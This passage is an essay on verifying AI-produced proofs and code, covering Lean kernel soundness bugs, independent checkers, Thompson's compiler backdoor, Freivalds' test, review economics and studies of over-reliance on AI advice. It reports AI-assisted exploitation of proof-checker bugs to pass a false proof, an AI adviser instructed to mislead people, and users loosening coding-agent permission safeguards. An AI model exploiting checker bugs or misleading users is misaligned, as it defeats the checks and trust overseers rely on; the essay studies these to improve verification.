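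On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof skipped no steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to the developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and they pushed a fix an hour after he reported it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that the kernel had not fully checked a complicated kind of definition called a nested inductive type. Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs, did not protect against the bug.

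A second checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it also accepted the disproof (Openwall, 2026). Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developer has since fixed.

This case shows that the value of a second checker depends on where errors come from. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely accept the same faulty proof by accident. But someone trying to cheat needs only one hole in each checker, and can exploit both in the same file. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is roughly right about the proof's inferences, but the checkers are more likely to fail together when someone is searching for a way to make them.

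De Moura expects more cases like Kumar's because AI systems are good at exploiting soundness bugs. Joachim Breitner, who also works on Lean, is less worried about models cheating unprompted. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he says he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone explicitly asked it to.

Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers and by testing them publicly. The Lean Kernel Arena runs 36 checkers, in languages that include Rust, Haskell and COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The checkers people used on the Riemann proof have not accepted any of the invalid proofs. But six of the 36 accept the same invalid proof, although those six include two pairs of variants.

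Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. On a million tests, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

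Breitner's own answer was con-leche, a checker formally proved never to accept a false proof. He had just finished it when Alpöge released the Riemann proof. The guarantee holds "relative to set theory", as the Lean and Mathlib communities put it, meaning that it assumes standard set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Hardly any mathematician worries that set theory is inconsistent, and a reader who did would have to doubt most of modern mathematics along with this proof.

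### A valid proof of something else

A kernel can test whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one people care about. Buzzard's two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean shows how easily the formal statement can differ from the intended one. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet the statement looks right and compiles without error.

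Someone would have noticed that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound checker. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 2, the theorem would have a one-line proof, since no number meets the condition. The Lean community adds that users can redefine the natural numbers or the basic operations on them, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

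Buzzard therefore sets four questions for anyone who meets Lean code that an AI has written. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Programs can answer the last three questions almost entirely. The first needs a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics, and how much that person must read varies enormously. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line using definitions that Mathlib's maintainers had already vetted. Buzzard's example of a longer statement is the Hodge conjecture, which needed over 10,000 lines that were not in Mathlib.

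The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem says, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for errors that would make the theorem false. If a faulty definition left a group out of the list, for example, no proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad, the list would cover more than it should, and the theorem would still be provable while saying less than mathematicians think.

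In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from one of its models. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary and so does not confirm the main result. A reader told that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture itself. Buzzard has no reason to think that the results would fail his four tests, but in November many had not yet gone through all of them.

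Code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Torres reports that Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and their colleague Circelli showed this in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Lean proof there does not correspond to the written one. It can still establish the theorem, but it provides no evidence that the paper's argument works, so anyone who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate steps has to check that step separately.

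The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, has started a registry called Palomar. The Lean FRO says the registry records the exact statement someone has verified, the libraries it depends on, and reviewers' comments. This makes it harder to cite a check as evidence for more than it covered.

When the author of a piece of code also writes its tests, the tests can repeat the author's misunderstanding of the task. Suppose a developer asks an agent for the total value of a customer's orders, and the agent wrongly assumes that cancelled orders count. It writes code that includes them, and a test with one completed order for £30 and one cancelled order for £20, expecting a total of £50. The test passes. It shows that the code does what the agent intended, and it will catch a later change that breaks this behaviour, but it cannot show that the total should have been £30. The test is even weaker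 if the agent runs its code first and copies the output into the test as the expected answer.

Someone else can write better tests if she works from the original request without looking at the code first. She may still share the author's misunderstanding, particularly if the request is vague. The Mathlib statement of the Riemann hypothesis resembles an excellent test of this kind, because other people wrote it for their own purposes before the proof existed.

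A reader can also test a statement indirectly. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's theorem with an earlier formal proof to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who suspected an error in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could read the inequality instead, which uses only arithmetic and logarithms.

### Thompson's compiler and the regress of checks

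Reading the kernel's source code is not enough to justify relying on it, because a computer runs only what a compiler has made of that code. In his 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that could add malicious code to the programs it compiled without leaving a trace in any source code.

He began by changing a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and secretly added a second password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler it was producing. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the corrupted compiler would get another corrupted compiler, which would still add the secret password to the login program.

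Reading source code therefore cannot show that the tools that process it are trustworthy. The same trick could corrupt an assembler or the hardware's built-in instructions. In principle, a corrupted compiler could recognise the source code of a Lean kernel and make the compiled kernel accept one particular false theorem.

David A. Wheeler developed a good defence called diverse double-compiling. Someone who doubts a compiler compiles its source code with an unrelated second compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and compares this final program with the original, bit by bit. If the compilers behave as they should, the two programs must be identical, so a hidden trick in the original would show up as a difference unless the second compiler contained a matching trick.

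The Lean checkers offer similar protection because the official kernel is written in C++ and nanoda in Rust, so one corrupted compiler would probably not affect both. The Arena also includes a checker written in assembly language, which needs no ordinary compiler. A faulty processor is also an unlikely explanation for the result, since dozens of people obtained the same export on their own machines.

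Checking has no natural end, because each check relies on something that a further check could examine. David Hume described the problem in 1739. Any calculation might be wrong, so we have to judge how reliable we are at calculating. That judgement could also be wrong, so we need another to assess it. Hume argued that each step reduces our confidence a little more, until none of the original belief is left.

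His last step doesn't follow. If I think my chance of having made a mistake is one in a thousand, I may be unsure of that figure, but the true chance could be lower as well as higher. Further checks also help less once the remaining sources of error are very unlikely, and a person can reasonably stop there. People who check a proof by reading it face the regress too, since they rely on their attention and their memory of earlier pages.

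### Checking a product without computing it

A check can be worth having even if it sometimes misses errors. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds described in 1977 shows how fast and reliable such a check can be. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B. The obvious check is to multiply them again. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the method taught in schools needs n³ multiplications, or a billion if n is 1,000.

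Freivalds' test uses a list r of n numbers, each of which is 0 or 1 according to a coin toss. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r:

A(Br) = Cr

If C is correct, the two sides are always equal. Multiplying a matrix by a list needs only n² multiplications, so one round takes about 3n², or three million when n is 1,000.

A small example shows how the test can miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the reported product C has 51 instead of 50. If the coins give r = (1, 1), then A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the test finds the error. If r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the test misses it. The test misses this error whenever the second coin gives 0, so the chance of a miss is exactly 1/2.

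The chance is never higher than that, whatever the error. Let D = AB − C, the table of errors. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero, say the one in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Toss all the coins except the one for r_j, and let S be the sum of the other terms in row i. The entry in that row will be

- S, if r_j = 0
- S + d_ij, if r_j = 1

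These two values differ because d_ij is not zero, so at most one of them can be zero. The last coin therefore exposes the error at least half the time.

Each round uses new coin flips, so the chance that all 20 rounds miss an error is at most (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For n = 1,000, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of the school method. For n = 10,000, they take 0.6%.

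The test's result doesn't depend on who produced C or how often that source has been right, so the test works even on the first product from a source nobody has used before, including a dishonest one. By the rule of three, it would take about three million clean results to show that a source errs less than once in a million. Such a record bounds the chance that the source makes an error, while the test bounds the chance of missing one.

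The checker relies on the coin flips that determine r being unpredictable. If the person who supplied C knew r in advance, they could choose errors that cancel out. The test also can't show whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply, just as checking a proof can't show whether its statement is the one intended.

Formal proofs can also take much less time to check than to find. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann proof for about six weeks. According to Head Topics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, when Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the checkers, nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. No comparably quick test exists for whether a program suits its users.

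### Tymoczko and Burge on computer proof

Philosophers began to argue about computer proof after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases. A computer took more than a thousand hours to work through them, and nobody could check them all by hand.

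Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read through one and see that it worked. The four-colour proof had a gap that only an experiment with a computer could fill, so our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, like knowledge in physics. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon first proves many results that others can follow. Later he announces theorems whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. For Tymoczko, an appeal to a computer has the same form, but it is better than an appeal to Simon because we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

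Tyler Burge denied that relying on a computer makes mathematical knowledge empirical. His argument starts with memory. A mathematician who works through a long proof on paper has to remember its earlier steps, but this doesn't turn her conclusion into an empirical claim about her memory, because memory only preserves the reasons she already had. In 1993 Burge argued that we get knowledge from other people in a similar way. Perception only gives us access to what they say, and we are entitled to accept an intelligible statement as true unless we have stronger reasons not to. In 1998 he extended the argument to computer proofs. A mathematician could learn a theorem from a computer and still know it a priori, meaning that her justification does not depend on experience.

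Burge's entitlement lapses when there are good reasons for doubt, and there are good reasons to doubt a language model's output. Models sometimes invent steps, and people have used them to build false proofs that a kernel accepted. A reader who knows this can't simply accept that Claude has proved a theorem. She needs evidence about kernels, compilers and the people who ran them, and most of this evidence is empirical. Tymoczko therefore describes the first days after Alpöge's announcement better than Burge does. Burge could still be right about a mathematician who has never had reason to doubt her proof checker.

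Formal proof weakens the comparison with Simon. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof assistant with a small kernel like Lean's. People no longer have to trust Appel and Haken's special-purpose programs, only a kernel that is also used for thousands of other theorems. If Simon had written his proofs so that any Martian could run them through a simple mechanical checker, the Martians would have had a much better reason to believe him than his reputation.

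### Whether checking replaces trust, moves it or shrinks it

The title of the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) suggests that checking replaces trust. It does replace trust in the source of the proof, since nobody has to believe that Claude is competent or that Alpöge is honest to accept it. Many people can also rerun the checks, so nobody has to rely on one person's word.

Checking a result always leaves something to be trusted. As noze, an Italian company, explains in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the kernel guarantees only the statement written in Lean, and a person has to read the translation of the conjecture into that statement. So it may be better to say that trust moves from whoever produced the proof to whoever checks it. The four views differ on what has moved. A mathematician who no longer asks whether the kernel works trusts it in Nguyen's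 sense, though she questioned everything Claude wrote. On the maker view, she trusts de Moura, Breitner and the others who wrote the checkers. Someone who believes that only people can be trusted would say she trusts Mathlib's maintainers and Rubinstein, who undertook to read definitions carefully and report results honestly, and who could let her down.

Checking the Riemann proof shrank what people had to trust, as well as moving their trust elsewhere. Instead of 17 million unread lines, they now rely on a one-line statement, some vetted definitions and a few short programs that experts had spent months trying to break. On the performance view, they also have far better evidence for everything they still rely on.

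How much a check reduces what must be trusted depends mainly on the length of the statement being checked. With the classification of finite simple groups, a reader still relies on 5,600 lines of definitions that perhaps nobody has checked in full. Checking ordinary software helps much less, because a complete specification may be almost as long as the program. A formal proof that a payroll program meets its specification would shift much of the reliance to whoever wrote the specification. The program would have fewer bugs, but it might still pay people the wrong amount if the specification is wrong.

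### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Even a perfect check of the proof would not explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Aristotle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why it is so, and several mathematicians complained that Alpöge had shown only that the hypothesis is true. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as saying that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. Brian Conrad of Stanford considered it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it.

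For many purposes, it is enough to know that the hypothesis is true. Thousands of published results assume it, and anyone using them can now drop that assumption without knowing anything about the proof. But someone who wants to prove a related theorem needs to know which ideas made this proof work and where they stop working. Understanding the proof also helps with checking, because a person who sees why a result holds may notice that the formal statement differs slightly from it.

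A proof that people can read is not necessarily more reliable. The day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, had worked without AI, and Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

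Mathematicians have begun to work out what the Lean proof says. The readable edition of Sernau's shortened version has about 300,000 lines. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but it still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the institute will consider awarding the prize only after an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

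## Deciding whether to check, and what people do in practice

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis deserves many independent checks, because thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true. A developer who accepts 50 endpoints a month can't give each one that much attention, and few need it, so she has to choose which to check and how carefully.

### When a check is worth its cost

On average, a check pays for itself if

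p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the result contains a serious error, d is the chance that the check would find it, L is the loss she avoids by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose an endpoint has a 2% chance of a serious fault and a review catches 60% of such faults. A fault that gets through costs $5,000 more than one the reviewer finds. The review is then worth

0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60

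If reviewing an endpoint takes $100 of a colleague's time and prevents an average of $60 in losses, the company loses an average of $40 on the review. If the endpoint handles payments and the possible loss is $50,000, the same review is worth $600, and the company gains $500. The review breaks even when the possible loss is about $8,300.

Even a reviewer who caught every fault would not change the answer for the cheaper endpoint, because the review would save only $100 on average, which is what it costs.

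Cheap checks should usually come first. An automated test that costs $5 and catches 40% of faults is worth $40 on the $5,000 endpoint. If the endpoint passes, the chance of a fault falls from 2% to about 1.2%, and a review is then worth about $36 instead of $60. The review is worth even less if the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the test.

### Böckeler's three questions

Birgitta Böckeler, who writes about AI-assisted programming at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, makes a similar judgement without the arithmetic. In *I still care about the code* (2025), she weighs three things. Impact is how bad a failure would be, for instance whether someone will phone her in the middle of the night. The probability of a failure depends on how complex the problem is and whether the AI has the context it needs. Detectability is how likely she is to catch a problem, given the reviews and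 other safeguards.

Impact corresponds to L and probability to p. Detectability resembles d but has the opposite effect. Böckeler cares most about reading code when detectability is low, whereas under the rule a check with a low d has little value. The two views are compatible because detectability covers everything that might catch a problem, while d covers only the check she is deciding whether to make.

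The rule can take account of the other safeguards. Let s be the chance that tests, monitoring or users catch a fault before it does much harm, and let d be the chance that a review finds a fault they would miss. The review is then worth

p × (1 − s) × d × L

For the $50,000 endpoint, safeguards that catch 80% of faults reduce the value of a review from $600 to $120. If they catch 90%, the review is worth only $60, which is less than it costs.

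Böckeler leaves out how much effort checking takes, so she can't use her questions to decide whether to spend ten minutes or a day on a piece of code, but they are much easier to answer than the rule's. Her minimum is to stay on top of the test code, which is sensible because the tests do much to make other faults detectable.

### When nobody knows the numbers

A developer can use the 3/n bound to get a ceiling for p from a clean record, but she has no record for a new kind of task. L is often harder to estimate, because a few rare faults can account for most of the loss. Suppose 95% of faults cost $500 to fix, and the other 5% leak customers' records and cost $500,000. The average loss is about $25,500. A developer who has dealt with ten faults has a 60% chance of having seen only $500 ones, and if so she will probably put L at $500. She would then value a review at $6, when it is worth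 about $306.

She can still work backwards from the cost. A $100 review that catches 60% of faults pays for itself whenever p × L is more than about $167. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200,000 leak is enough, and she may be able to judge whether that is plausible without knowing either number exactly.

The rule also assumes that only averages matter. A large company can absorb an occasional $500,000 loss, but if the same loss would bankrupt a freelancer, the freelancer has good reason to pay for checks that cost more than they save on average.

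### Losses that fall on other people

Böckeler suggests that developers imagine being on call and ask themselves at what point they would be happy to deploy a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. The question works because a developer on call suffers some of the consequences of her mistakes, such as lost sleep. Customers can suffer worse ones, such as having their medical records leaked.

Suppose $5,000 of the $50,000 loss would fall on the company and $45,000 on its customers. The review is then worth $60 to the company, so the company will skip it if it costs $100, even though it is worth $600 to the company and its customers combined.

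Counting everyone's losses corrects the calculation, but the decision may still be unfair. If the review cost $700, the company should skip it under the rule, because it would save only $600. But the company would keep the $700, and its customers would bear most of a risk they had never heard of. Telling them about the risk and promising to compensate them would answer much of this objection. Without such steps, Willison's guilt about unread code can be reasonable even if reading it would cost more than it saved.

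One developer's estimate of losses leaves out some that are spread across many organisations. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that many organisations in fields such as health care may use the same AI system. If they all stop checking it, one weakness can harm them all at once.

### Checking a random sample

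A company can check some of its output rather than all or none of it. Suppose an agent produces 500 endpoints a month, each review costs $100, reviews catch 60% of faults, and each missed fault costs $5,000. If 2% of the endpoints are faulty, reviewing them all costs $50,000 and prevents $30,000 in losses. But the company may be wrong about the 2%. If the true figure is 10%, the same reviews would prevent $150,000 in losses.

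Reviewing 30 randomly chosen endpoints costs $3,000 and helps the company tell these cases apart. The reviewers would find two or more faults 54% of the time if the fault rate is 10%, but only 5% of the time if it is 2%. If they find two, the company has good reason to start reviewing everything. At the lower rate, the 30 reviews also save $1,800 on average, so the net cost of the information is $1,200.

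Reviewing a sample makes sense when the company is unsure of the fault rate and expects to keep using the same source, because what it learns will affect many later decisions. When each fault is very expensive, a sample misses too much. If a fault costs $50,000, every review is worth $600 even at the 2% rate, and a sample of 30 would probably catch none of the ten or so faulty endpoints. A team can combine full review and sampling by checking every endpoint that handles permissions and a random few of the rest. Once the team knows the fault rate well, and if the losses are small, it needs only enough reviews to notice a change, such as one that comes with a new model.

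### How shortcuts come to seem safe

Willison sees an element of "normalization of deviance" in his own work with coding agents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to accept the damage as normal. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed on Challenger, and all seven astronauts died.

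It is reasonable to learn from success. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and the 24 safe flights before it were some evidence of safety, though they were also compatible with losing the shuttle on one flight in nine. The more serious mistake was to count flights with damaged seals as successes, even though the damage was a warning.

A developer makes the same mistake if she notices an odd result from code she hasn't read, patches it in a minute and carries on as before. She can also go wrong by gradually skipping more kinds of review. She first skips reviews of simple endpoints, then of one that involves a login, and later of one that sets permissions. Each step is small, but the last task is very different from the ones she has evidence about. One precaution is to decide beforehand what would make her start reading again, such as any fault at all or a new version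 of the model.

Users of Claude Code have been removing its safeguards in a way that fits Vaughan's account. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Some of these users may have had good evidence that removing the safeguards was safe, or may have worked where little could go wrong, so the figures alone don't show carelessness.

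### What experienced users of coding agents do

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

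This is plausible, but not every interruption is a check. About 32% of the interruptions in a large sample supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't prove that experience changed anyone's habits, because people who found the agent unreliable early on had less reason to continue to 750 sessions.

Users still make some decisions when they don't approve each step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, and a novice's to about five. Claude rated the users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify, so the "experts" include people who are good at saying what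 needs checking, whatever their job.

Anthropic's figures cover only its own products, and they count approvals and interruptions without showing how many mistakes people caught.

### Reviewers who catch fewer mistakes

The chance that a check finds an error depends partly on the checker's skill. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose the skills they need to judge when to rely on it. They contrast this with calculators, which have made many people slower at mental arithmetic, a loss that matters little because calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for writing and critical reasoning, skills people also need to evaluate the models' answers.

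Some of the best measurements of lost skill come from medicine. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there started using an AI system that points out possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign patients at random, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. Shen and Tamkin's experiments on debugging also suggest that using AI can weaken programming skill.

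Applying the checking rule to one result at a time is a problem when reviewers lose skill. A review of the $50,000 endpoint is worth $600 if the reviewer catches 60% of faults and $300 if they catch 30%. If they catch less than 10%, the review is worth less than the $100 it costs. Following the rule therefore leads to fewer reviews as reviewers get worse, and they get worse still with less practice. Some reviews are worth doing at a loss because they keep reviewers skilled enough to do the more important ones.

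People's attention can fail much faster than their skill. For Anthropic's study of permission requests, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default on most individual and team plans.

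Anthropic had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they may be more careful with their own projects. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who clicked through fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 requests.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most commands are harmless, which explains much of the difference. A plan is also easier to judge, because users can compare it with what they wanted.

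Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that if a system only requires people to approve or reject, they can do so without understanding anything. Lumbroso also cites research in which adding explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong, while sources they could check helped them tell which were right.

### Relying on AI without trusting it

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what a person does, regardless of how she feels about the adviser. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that measured these errors and argue that people's trust ratings do not show whether they rely on AI in the right cases.

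Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found that students relied more on the source they trusted less. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants, who knew the subject and where learners struggle, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They distrusted AI, which one called "terrible at math", but used it because nobody would judge them and it was always available, including at 2 AM, when one student said it was the "only option".

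A study of eight volunteers cannot show how common this is, and the students reported their own reliance. But their accounts suggest that making AI seem less trustworthy would do little to change how much they use it.

In a larger experiment, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested how warnings affect trust. Their paper, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, describes showing 500 American adults five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. One group of 116 saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, with examples of bad answers.

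Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual notice and 2.73 with the cards. It was lower when the cards described risks specific to health. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to use a language model. Confidence averaged 3.97 with the notice and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among participants who saw only the notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. Many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The experiment shows that warnings can change people's opinions, but Zhou and colleagues did not observe anyone relying on a chatbot, so it is unknown whether the warnings prevent mistakes.

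### How readily people follow wrong advice

The strongest recent evidence on over-reliance comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the first three experiments, psychology students answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for a particular answer.

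For some students, the adviser was right on all of the first four questions. For others, it was right on half or none of them. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each question? | Adviser right on all of the first four | Right on half | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
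| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversations only | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third, conversations only | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When students learned the right answers, they relied less on an adviser that had misled them. Otherwise, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance.

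The 61% in the first experiment should be compared with about 40%, the rate at which students would have switched by guessing at random, because they were very unsure about the fifth question. The third experiment was a harder test, because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Even so, nearly half of those without feedback gave up the right answer after talking to an adviser that had been wrong every time. About half of the 420 students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The hints changed 17% of answers, compared with 42% for the conversations.

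Jones and colleagues also asked students what they thought of the adviser. In the second experiment, students thought the always-wrong adviser had made incorrect statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally on the last question.

These students were more discerning on the four earlier questions, which they felt surer about. When the adviser disagreed with them, they switched 83% of the time if it was right and 53% of the time if it was wrong. People can evidently check advice against what they already know, but they usually ask for it on unfamiliar subjects.

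Reliance also started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. But the students had no other source to consult and lost nothing by being wrong. The AI also had instructions to persuade them, which most assistants don't have.

Quiz teams with two AI helpers did much better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). When they started with the right answer, AI advice misled them only 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to get help from it. But when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the teams abandoned more than 10% of their right answers. They treated the agreement as independent confirmation, though the two models may make the same mistakes.

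Whether people rely on AI more than on other people depends on what they need from it. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) found the opposite in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand over money and the other decides how much to return. 73% of players handed over the money when a person would decide how much to return, compared with 62% when an AI would decide on that person's behalf. One explanation is that people expect AI to know the answer to a physics question but doubt that it will be fair to them.

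### Whether people feel betrayed by a machine

Economists often measure the fear of betrayal by what people will give up to avoid it. In 2004, Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how likely a good outcome had to be before they would take a risk. People showed what is called betrayal aversion, demanding better odds when another person would decide the outcome than when chance would, though they stood to lose the same amount.

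*Till Tech Do Us Part* tested for the same aversion in an experimental financial market, where human and algorithmic advisers posed an identical risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made people less willing to delegate to a human adviser but not to an algorithm, as the person-only view predicts.

An older experiment suggests that people can fear something like betrayal by an object. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two airbags. With the first, 2% of drivers in serious crashes would die. With the second, 1% would die from the crash and another 0.01% would be killed by the airbag itself. Most people chose the first, although it nearly doubled their risk of death. When the additional 0.01% of deaths had a cause other than the airbag, most chose the safer option.

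People seem to mind harm especially when it comes from something meant to protect them, such as an airbag. Nguyen could say that drivers make an airbag part of how they keep themselves safe, so its failure feels like a betrayal. A defender of the maker view could answer that drivers would feel betrayed by the manufacturer. The experiment doesn't decide between these views, because every airbag has a maker. It also measured choices rather than feelings of betrayal, and someone may avoid an airbag that can kill her simply because she dreads it.

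People seem to distinguish moral failures by machines from ordinary malfunctions. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites Clark, who holds that failures of integrity by automated systems reduce trust more than failures of competence do. But people can lose a lot of trust without feeling betrayed, since someone who learns that a system is dishonest has good reason to expect more wrong answers from it.

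People may also misjudge which kind of failure they have encountered. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the always-wrong adviser had instructions to mislead the students. Students who had this adviser rated that possibility at 5.9 out of 7, but they rated the possibility that it had made mistakes almost as high, at 5.7. A person might therefore feel only disappointed when someone has deliberately deceived her, or feel betrayed when a machine has made a mistake.

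### Which view fits the findings

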